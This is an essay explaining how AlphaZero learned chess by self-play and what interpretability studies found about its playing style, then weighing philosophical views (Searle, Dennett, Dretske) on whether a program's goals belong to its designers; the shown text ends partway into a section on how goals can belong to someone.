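# Whether AlphaZero's Strategic Preferences Belong to Its Designers

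## How AlphaZero was built and how it learned to play

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, announced it in December 2017 and published the full account in the journal *Science* a year later. Earlier chess programs contained a great deal of human chess knowledge, but AlphaZero started with little more than the rules. At the end of each game it received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program.

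AlphaZero also developed its own way of playing. Kasparov (2018), a former world champion, observed in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that it put the activity of its pieces above material, the total worth of the pieces on the board. He added that conventional wisdom had expected endless dry manoeuvring from a near-perfect machine. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes early sacrifices that brought an advantage only much later in the game. A strategic preference is a stable tendency to choose or value one kind of position or move over another, and a player's style is the whole pattern of its strategic preferences. Nobody at DeepMind had written a preference for active pieces into the program. The designers learned what the style was much as everyone else did, by having strong players look at the games.

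One view in the philosophy of mind holds that a program's goals are really its programmers' goals, which seems about right for most chess programs. Kasparov agrees, but thinks AlphaZero is an exception because it "programs itself". David Silver, who led the work, supports both positions in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). He calls the program's insights creative because humans did not give them to it, and a few answers later describes the method as a way for a system to learn to achieve "the goals we set it". Both remarks are true of AlphaZero, which makes the case hard.

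There are three views of whose preferences these are. On the inherited view, they belong to the designers, who set the goal and built the process, so any purpose in the program comes from them. On the learned view, the preferences are the system's own, because they grew out of its training and now govern its choices, and no designer held them or put them there. On the projected view, they belong to nobody, because there are only moves, which observers find it convenient to describe as a player's likes and dislikes. Judging between these views requires knowing what DeepMind put into the program and how the rest developed.

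### What the designers supplied and what they left out

The 2016 version of Stockfish makes the best comparison. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it scored a position. People had chosen a long list of features, such as point values for the pieces, tables of good and bad squares, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the pair of bishops. The programmers gave each feature a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the score was the weighted sum. An opening book chose the first moves, and a table of solved endgames gave the best move once six or sometimes seven pieces remained. If such a program favours bishops, one can find the number responsible in the source code and ask who put it there.

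AlphaZero used none of this. Silver and colleagues list five pieces of game knowledge that it did use. The network's inputs and outputs have the shape of the board. The search uses the complete rules of the game. The rules also determine how the program encodes positions and moves. The typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the exploration noise, and the typical length of a game sets the limit at which an unfinished game is scored as a draw.

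That list covers only domain knowledge. The designers also chose a learning method, a kind of network, a search formula and dozens of numbers. The table shows the main choices, with the values for chess.

| What the designers supplied | In chess |
|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, the end of the game, the result |
| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares |
| Move encoding | 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal ones removed |
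| Network | 20 layers of one repeated design, ending in two outputs |
| Tree search | 800 simulated lines of play before each training move |
| Reward | +1, 0 or −1, at the end of the game only |
| Exploration noise | A quarter of the weight on first moves in the search comes from random noise |
| Length limit | A draw after 512 moves, counting both sides |
| Training settings | 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions; a step size falling from 0.2 to 0.0002 |

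The board encoding, where a preference might have entered, records where the pieces stand, but not that a knight is worth about three pawns or that a knight in the centre is better than one in the corner. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark the pieces' locations, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions. Seven further grids hold the side to move, the move count, the castling rights and the count of moves without progress.

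The rules of chess determine who has won, but not how much a draw is worth relative to a win. AlphaZero's designers chose to set the reward for a draw exactly halfway between the rewards for a loss and a win, in line with tournament practice.

DeepMind carried over most of the other settings from AlphaGo Zero, its earlier Go program, whose search settings it had tuned for strength at Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the *Science* paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that only the exploration noise and the schedule of step sizes varied from game to game. On this account, nobody tuned the search to chess or to a particular way of playing it.

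The designers gave AlphaZero no piece values, openings, strategic principles or human games. It still arrived at much that humans had found. According to the 2017 paper, each of the twelve most popular human openings appeared regularly in its training games. But leaving out human games did make a difference, at least in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the self-taught AlphaGo Zero with a second network of the same design, trained to predict human players' moves. The second network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

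### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, either immediately or later, and the learning procedure makes the actions that led to good rewards more likely. The system has no right answers to copy, unlike in supervised learning, where it learns to reproduce the answers given with its examples, such as the moves masters played in positions from their games.

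A policy is a rule that gives each available move a probability. The value of a position is the average reward expected if play continues from it under a given policy. Policy evaluation estimates these values for the current policy, and policy improvement uses the estimates to build a better policy. Policy iteration alternates the two. Silver and colleagues present the training method of AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero shares, as an approximate version of policy iteration.

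AlphaZero computes both its policy and its value estimates with a single neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a position s and outputs a policy p, which gives a probability for each move, and a value v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the side to move. The parameters are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless at first.

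### How the search picks moves

AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability in p. The search looks ahead through possible moves, guided by the network, and consists of many simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the resulting value back to every move that led there.

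For every move it has considered, the search keeps three numbers:

- P, the probability from the policy output;
- N, the number of simulations that have gone through the move;
- Q, the average of the values that those simulations brought back, seen from the side choosing the move, and 0 if there have been none.

At each point in a simulation the search takes the move for which Q + U is largest, where

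U = k · P · √T / (1 + N)

and T is the number of visits so far to all the moves available at that point. The term Q favours moves that have turned out well. The term U favours moves that the network rates as probable and that the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as N grows. Early on, then, the policy output largely decides where the search looks, and with more simulations the accumulated values take over. The factor k sets the balance between the two. In DeepMind's pseudocode, of which erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, keeps a copy, k starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800.

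During training, the designers added random noise to P at the first move of each search. Without it, the search might never try a move that the untrained network happened to rate near zero. The search can still reject such a move after exploring the positions that follow.

### The training loop

Self-play is training in which a system generates its own data by playing games against itself. AlphaZero's self-play and the adjustment of its network run side by side, in a loop:

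1. From the current position the program runs 800 simulations. The share of visits that each legal move received forms a list of proportions, π.
2. The program plays a move. For the first thirty moves of the game, fifteen by each side, it draws the move at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
3. This goes on until the game ends. The rules give the result z, and the program stores every position of the game with its π and with z as seen by the side to move.
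4. Meanwhile a separate process draws 4,096 stored positions at random, compares the network's outputs with the stored π and z, and changes the parameters slightly to bring them closer.
5. After every 1,000 such steps the newer network becomes available for self-play, and the loop continues with it.

AlphaZero can improve by learning only from itself because looking ahead usually yields a better choice of move than the policy output alone. This makes π a slightly better policy than p, and training pulls p towards π. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that new self-play games are slightly better than those already stored, because self-play involves search. The rules also score any line of search that reaches the end of the game, so a checkmate counts as a win however bad the network is.

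The quantity that step 4 reduces is called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the value output, so the first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second term compares two lists, the search proportions π and the policy output p. It is minus the sum, over all moves, of each move's share in π times the natural logarithm of its probability in p (the raised T means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products). It is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters θ, and c is a small constant, 0.0001. This term keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps prevent the network from merely memorising its games. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss and moves the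 parameter a little that way.

### One update in numbers

Take an invented position with three legal moves. Move A wins a pawn, move B gives up a pawn to free the other pieces, and move C is a quiet retreat. Suppose the value output is 0.10, a slight advantage, and the rest is as follows. (The noise is left out, and k is 1.25.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output p, used as P | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
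| Visits N after 100 simulations | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| Average value Q | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| U | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Q + U | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | 200 | 520 | 80 |
| Search proportions π | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Policy output after one update | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The network assigned the sacrifice B a low probability, and the search tried it only five times in the first hundred simulations. Those five returned good values, so the next simulation went to B, as did most of the later ones. If the player whose turn it was goes on to win, z = 1 and the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second is 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.65 × 2.30 + 0.10 × 0.92, or about 1.76. Without the small term for the parameters, the loss is about 2.57.

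A real update changes millions of parameters, each of which affects every position. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that training adjusts v directly, along with the raw scores from which the network computes p. The slope of the loss with respect to v is 2(v − z) = −1.8, and with respect to each move's score it is p − π, which gives 0.25 for A, −0.55 for B and 0.30 for C. With a step of 0.2, AlphaZero's initial step size, v rises from 0.10 to 0.46, the probabilities change to those in the last row, and the loss drops to 1.96. In similar positions, the search will then try B a little sooner.

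B gains because lines through B returned high values, which came from a network trained on the results of earlier games. Nothing in this calculation refers to pawns or freedom of movement.

If the player had lost instead, z would be −1 and v would fall to −0.34, but the new probabilities would be the same, because the target for the policy output is π, which the search produced before the game ended. The result therefore affects the policy only indirectly, by correcting the value estimates that steer later searches, which in turn set new targets for the policy. A single lucky sacrifice changes very little. A tendency to sacrifice can build up only if such positions keep leading to good results, or at least if the network keeps estimating that they will.

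### The scale of training and the matches with Stockfish

DeepMind ran this loop for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion training examples. According to the 2017 paper, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself during training. For the run in the *Science* paper, 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games and 16 of a newer type trained the network. Training took about nine hours, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four. Silver and colleagues report that independent runs all reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky start.

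The first match, in 2017, had 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. For the *Science* paper, DeepMind arranged a longer match against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. Each program had three hours per game plus fifteen seconds per move, and ran on the hardware it was designed for. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

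Further matches addressed the more obvious doubts. AlphaZero won from common human openings and from the opening positions of the 2016 championship. It beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and it beat the championship version even when AlphaZero had a tenth of the thinking time. The matches show that self-play produced a very strong player, but not that its style was the only way to be that strong. More than four games in five were drawn, so there may be other ways of playing well.

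AlphaZero's method is still in use. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes Leela as an engine based on AlphaZero's model, with distributed training. Since 2022, Leela has used transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. Stockfish relied on its handcrafted evaluation until August 2020, when it got its first neural network, according to *Stockfish (chess)*. The Stockfish project trained the network for version 19, from 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

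## What AlphaZero's style consists of and how it was measured

Kasparov attributed a strategic preference to AlphaZero when he remarked that it puts activity above material. Checking his claim requires a definition of "strategic preference" precise enough to apply to a program's numbers as well as its moves.

### What counts as a strategic preference

A program has a strategic preference for a measurable feature of a position, such as material balance or piece mobility, if it does either of two things over a wide range of positions: give higher values to positions with more of the feature, other things being equal, or give more weight to moves that increase it. One sacrifice in one game is therefore not a preference. A program that prefers activity to material accepts less material in return for enough activity, and the less activity it requires, the stronger the preference.

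For moves there is a simple measure, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, apply to Leela. Multiply the change in c that each legal move brings by the weight P that the program gives the move, and add up the results:

Δc = Σ P(move) · (c after the move − c before it)

In the invented position used earlier to illustrate training, move A wins a pawn, B gives one up and C leaves material unchanged. The policy output gave these moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so the expected change in material is 0.50 − 0.10, or +0.40 pawns. The search proportions were 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, which give an expected change of −0.40 pawns. In this position, the search therefore favours giving up material, while the policy output favours gaining it.

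### Three places where a preference can lie

AlphaZero can have a preference in its policy output, its value output or the moves it chooses after search, but only the moves are visible on the board. Training makes the three more consistent, but they never match completely.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had AlphaZero choose moves in three ways. The first used only the policy output. The second used only the value output, scoring the position after each legal move and picking the move with the best score. The third used the usual search, with 400 simulations.

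| How AlphaZero chose its moves | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Value output alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Search | 2470 | 95.6% |

The top and bottom rows are 693 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, which means the searching version should score about 98% against the policy output alone. Differences in strength need not be differences in style, but these show that one network can yield three rather different players. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) also demonstrates the mismatch in versions of AlphaZero trained on two much simpler games, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example in which the policy output picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss.

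Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found a disagreement about style within Leela's network. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer already favoured the right move but the final policy output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the policy output chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy's choice. The search used in training gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. In these positions, Leela is cautious if judged by its policy output but bold if judged by its value output or its search. The researchers selected the puzzles for this kind of failure, so the percentages do not measure how often it happens in ordinary play, and most of the solutions are forcing moves rather than long-term investments. Even so, a statement such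 as "the program likes sacrifices" should specify which output it describes.

### What strong players saw

Players judge the moves AlphaZero makes after search. Kasparov wrote that the positions it preferred looked risky and aggressive to him, and admitted to being pleased that it had a dynamic, open style like his own. That is a reason for some caution, since he may have noticed most readily what he liked. (He also holds that the style "reflects the truth", which is a claim about where it comes from.)

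The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied the games in their book *Game Changer* (2019). *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites the book for AlphaZero's preference for moves such as a4 and h4, which push a pawn at the edge of the board two squares forward. Beginners learn to bring out their pieces and fight for the centre instead. McGrath and colleagues cite the book for the observation that AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 assess unequal material differently.

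The published version of the Schut study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), contains an annotated queen sacrifice that gives an idea of such play. In the position it describes, White has a bishop to bring out. The natural square is e3, near the centre, and a grandmaster given the position chose it. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, further up the board. In the line it calculates, Black chases the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference from playing it there at once is that Black's pawn has moved one square.

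Black then castles, which puts the king behind that pawn, and a few moves later attacks White's queen. White lets Black take it and gets a knight and a bishop in return. A queen is usually counted as nine points, and a knight and bishop together as six. White doesn't get a quick win for the lost points and goes on developing pieces. But according to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be lost.

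The sacrifice depends on one small detail, so it says little about how AlphaZero weighs material in general. That takes measurements over many positions.

### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again for a million steps, saving versions of the network, or checkpoints, at intervals. They then looked for human chess concepts in the checkpoints. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation, including mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 more, such as whether the player to move has both bishops.

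Their tool was the linear probe. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, fitted to predict a concept:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and ĉ the prediction. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe would pick up what was already in the network and not work out the concept for itself. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

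r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Repeating this for every concept, layer and checkpoint shows when in training a concept becomes readable, and where in the network.

After ten layers and 64,000 training steps, probes could predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all its features, with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 steps and then quickly became readable, with most of the improvement in the first ten layers. The researchers ran the same probes on the raw board encoding and on an untrained network. The probes performed poorly there for many concepts, so training had made the information about those concepts available.

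After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became less predictable from the network's later layers. McGrath and colleagues connect this with Sadler and Regan's observation about unequal material. They also mention the more ordinary possibility that the network uses some information in its early layers and then discards it.

### Which concepts predict the value output

A concept may be readable from the network and still make no difference to its evaluations. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, in which they predicted the value output from six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The formula was

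v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range of the value output, −1 to +1. The researchers first divided each concept by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, to make the weights comparable. For every checkpoint, they then found the weights that gave the smallest average error over 100,000 positions. They regard the way these weights change during training as a "surrogate" for AlphaZero's style.

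If the weights were 0.6 for material and 0.3 for mobility (invented figures), a player one standard deviation behind in material and two ahead in mobility would have an even position, since −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. The ratio of the weights determines how much mobility makes up for a given loss of material, so a preference for activity over material would appear in the value output as a higher weight on mobility relative to material.

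In the 2021 preprint, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and mobility, king safety and threats at 32,000. In the published 2022 version, which averages over three training runs, material and space are detectable as early as 2,000 steps. The subtler concepts become detectable only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000. Material comes before mobility and king safety in both versions, but space appears late only in the preprint.

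A separate regression, using only the numbers of pieces, estimated how much AlphaZero values each piece on average, relative to a pawn. After 128,000 steps, the values for knights, bishops, rooks and queens were close to the conventional ones. This does not refute Kasparov, who was comparing AlphaZero with other players and programs. A direct test of his claim would be to fit the same formula to another strong player's evaluations and compare the rates of exchange. Even that could miss a lot, because the formula gives mobility the same value in every position, whereas the queen sacrifice worked only with a pawn on h6.

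McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that a concept correlates with the network's activations, not that the network uses it. The network may instead contain something that tends to accompany the concept. Imbalance, for example, could be read from the early layers, but its weight in predicting the value output was close to zero. Similarly, the regression on the value output can show that positions with more mobility receive higher values, but not that mobility is the reason.

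It is hard to test a concept's effect by changing it alone and observing the output, because chess concepts are difficult to separate. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. The analysis also leaves out AlphaZero's search, its concepts reflect the judgement of Stockfish's programmers, and a probe with few weights may miss a concept spread over many activations.

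Sandmann and colleagues went beyond correlation in Leela by shifting the network's activations in a direction that made the policy output give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles described above. Shifts in random directions had much less effect on a general set of puzzles. Something corresponding to caution therefore influences Leela's choice of moves. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on AlphaZero in this way.

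### How the play changed during training

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the McGrath study, studied the same question by looking at games. He compared the versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, using 100 games between each version and the next. He gave his assessment before seeing the measurements, but he may have known which version was which.

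The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against its predecessor. Kramnik thought the predecessor evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one 79 times and lost once. Kramnik saw king safety as the main difference between them, because the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. The 128,000-step version won 52 games against the 64,000-step one and lost 8. It was better at predicting which attacks would succeed, and sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

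His account fits the regression, in which material comes first and king safety later. In his account, some of AlphaZero's progress between 64,000 and 128,000 steps was in refuting sacrifices, which complicates the idea that its preference for them simply grew during training.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before slower positional play. To check, the researchers had the versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added an estimated 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Training from 64,000 to 128,000 steps added an estimated 152 and 123. The gains were larger in the sharp openings, which fits Kramnik's impression, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

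At the start of training, the policy output spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. After a million steps, the spread had narrowed to the equivalent of an even choice among about seven, though runs from different seeds did not always settle on the same openings. Recorded human play became more varied over time, from the equivalent of barely more than one first move before 1800 to nearly four at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's favourite first move, because training games are quick and contain deliberate randomness.

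### Concepts that human games lack

All these methods start from human ideas, so they could miss anything in AlphaZero's style that people have no word for. Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts without naming them in advance. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations along them. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

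v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Among all such lists they took the one with the smallest total weight. The result stands for something that the preferred line has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Because it contrasts what the search chose with what it turned down, this method comes closer than the probes to the preferences that players see on the board.

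Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. For the first, the researchers took an early checkpoint that rarely chose the same move as the finished network in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, a step that removed 97.6% of the concepts. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the checkpoint much less, so the gain did not come from extra practice alone. The second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the activations produced by AlphaZero's own games than from those produced by human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. "Absent from human play" is therefore a statistical claim here and does not establish that no grandmaster ever had the idea.

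The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts that remained. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

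| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because with that mixture of gains and losses the standard error across concepts has to be at least 0.3. The improvement is still noticeable, but less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

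It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied other difficult puzzles, and the second set may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. That would also be a lesson about AlphaZero's style, but a vaguer one than the researchers meant to teach.

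The grandmasters called some of the ideas clever and others "not natural". In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would go ahead with the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides. The first point agrees with Kasparov and is based on examples that a procedure selected without human labels, although people again interpreted them.

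### Comparing whole styles

Recent work on chess programs also measures style without breaking it down into concepts. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, then tests whether each model gives higher probabilities to its own master's moves in unseen games than to the other masters' moves. The paper notes that style is hard to isolate at this level because top players have wide repertoires and often choose the same accurate move. Isolating AlphaZero's style should be even harder.

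Imitations of a chess player are usually judged by how often they pick the same move as the player. Sogliuzzo and Rautureau (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object that this penalises the natural variation in a person's play and ignores long-run consistency. They instead compress positions onto a common grid and compare how two players' moves are distributed over it, which successfully distinguishes individual players. Such a measure could establish that AlphaZero plays differently from Stockfish or Kasparov, including in ways nobody has named. It would not show whether the difference involves activity or material, which still requires concepts and people to interpret them.

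## What it means to say that a program's goals are its programmers'

Measurements can show that AlphaZero gives up material for activity more readily than another player does, but not whose preference that is. The view that a program's preferences belong to its programmers is older than the electronic computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* traces it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Arthur Samuel also held a version of it, although his checkers program learned well enough to beat him. Philosophers have since tried to make the view precise by distinguishing several ways a thing can have a meaning or a purpose.

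### Thirst in a person, a sentence and a lawn

In philosophy, intentionality means aboutness and has no special connection with doing things on purpose. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) illustrates this with a belief about icebergs, which has aboutness that an iceberg itself lacks. Desires have intentionality too. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who wants a mosquito to go away has a desire directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving. Goals therefore raise the same issues as beliefs and sentences.

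In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the philosopher John Searle compares three statements: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". Searle's thirst really is directed at something, since it involves a desire to drink. He calls this directedness intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original. The French sentence literally has a meaning, but only because French speakers use it to express what they think and feel. The same letters might have meant something else, or nothing. The sentence's intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from how people use a thing or from their attitudes towards it. A map of California also has derived intentionality. The lawn has no intentionality, and Searle describes it as if it were thirsty only because it lacks water, as a thirsty person does. He classes the thermostat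 that "perceives" a change in temperature with the lawn.

A chess program's goals are its programmers' under only one of these three models. If the program's goal of winning is like the meaning of a map, then people gave it that goal. If it is like the lawn's thirst, the program has no goal, and talk of one is just a convenient way of describing its moves. Anyone who relies on Searle for the view that a program's goals are its programmers' therefore has to show that those goals are like the map's meaning rather than the lawn's thirst.

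Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), gives a common reason for thinking that some intentionality must be original. A sentence means what it does because speakers associate it with a thought. If that thought had its meaning only because a further thought interpreted it, the further thought would need another, and so on without end. The main objection to the distinction between original and derived intentionality, which Dennett presses in his article with Haugeland, is that no intentionality is original, even in people. On this view, a shopping list stored in someone's brain has the same derived status as one written on paper. Searle replies to such critics that if they give up the difference between real and as-if intentionality, they must say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. Searle seems right about stones, but his reply does not settle what to say about things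 more complicated than a stone and simpler than a person.

Those who accept the distinction disagree about what a machine would need in order to have original intentionality. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) observes that a book does nothing with its sentences, which is one reason to attribute them to the author. If a robot acted on its opinions, defended them and revised them when faced with contrary evidence, that would suggest they were its own. He also considers a stricter condition, that a system's beliefs and goals must matter to it. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Fred Dretske (1986) similarly holds that symbols carry information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them, and concludes that computers do not handle information in the true sense.

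Dretske also classified representations by where their function comes from. According to the summary in *The Nature of Consciousness*, people supply the functions of both map symbols and gauges, although a gauge is causally connected to what it indicates and a map symbol need not be. Only natural systems have functions of their own. A thermostat seems to be a gauge with a switch attached. Its sensor responds to heat whatever anyone thinks, but people decided that the sensor should control a furnace. The thermostat therefore has derived intentionality in Dretske's scheme but none in Searle's. Dretske's wider theory, the subject of Richardson's *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996), aims to explain how a physical thing could have meaning that nobody gave it, and learning is a large part of the explanation.

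One of Dretske's arguments would make original intentionality quite common. A compass indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even if the bears live in that direction. Replacing one description with another that fits the same place can therefore turn a true statement into a false one, which is a standard mark of intentionality. *Dretske's Compass*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out the argument in full and invites readers to look for counterexamples to the premise that this mark is enough for intentionality. If the argument works, AlphaZero's network presumably has some original intentionality too, but that would not show that it has goals, since a compass that indicates north is not trying to go there.

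### From what a symbol means to what a system aims at

Dennett and Haugeland briefly describe a line of thought that extends derived intentionality from meanings to goals. Dennett rejects it, and he and Haugeland remark that it "is not really an argument". It starts with an encyclopedia, which has derived intentionality. If someone puts the encyclopedia's contents into a computer that answers typed questions, the computer is still a tool, and its only goal, to answer correctly, is artificial and derived. A chess computer has the more independent goal of defeating its opponent, but on this view that goal is surely derived too.

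The step needs an argument, because a symbol's meaning depends on its users in a way that a system's aim may not. If French speakers agreed tomorrow that "soif" meant hunger, it would mean hunger, with no change to the ink on the page. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees would go on heating the room to 20 degrees whatever anyone agreed. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses the thermostat as the simplest example of a system with a goal. Bennett describes it as a system that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. The quotation marks are Bennett's, but the thermostat behaves this way whether or not anyone interprets it. A system's aim therefore seems to be partly a fact about the system itself.

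A defender of the step can reply that a goal sets a standard of success, besides being a state that a system tends to reach. If someone holds dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor in a warm room, the furnace comes on. Physically, nothing has gone wrong, since the switch always closes when the sensor is cold. Turning on the furnace is a mistake only because people put the thermostat there to keep the room, and not merely the sensor, at the right temperature.

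Dennett and Haugeland describe a coin machine that makes the dependence on people even clearer. An American drinks machine accepts quarters and also Panamanian quarter-balboas, since American mints struck these from the same metal stock. In the United States, the machine makes an error whenever it accepts a quarter-balboa. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes the error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so its purpose depends on the people who put it to use.

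This argument works well for coin machines, and it shows that at least some goals depend on people in the same way the meanings of words do. It is less decisive for a system with a built-in standard of success. When AlphaZero lost a training game, the learning procedure changed the network's parameters accordingly, whether or not anyone was watching. People chose the reward, but after that it operated within the training process. The coin machine has no comparable standard, so accepting the wrong coin does not change how it behaves.

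### Four ways for a goal to belong to someone

Even if a program's goals are derived, they need not derive from its programmers. The people who gave the coin machine its purpose in Panama had not built it. Kenneth Sayre, who like Searle denied that computers have intentionality in themselves, attributed the meaning of their symbols to both programmers and users.

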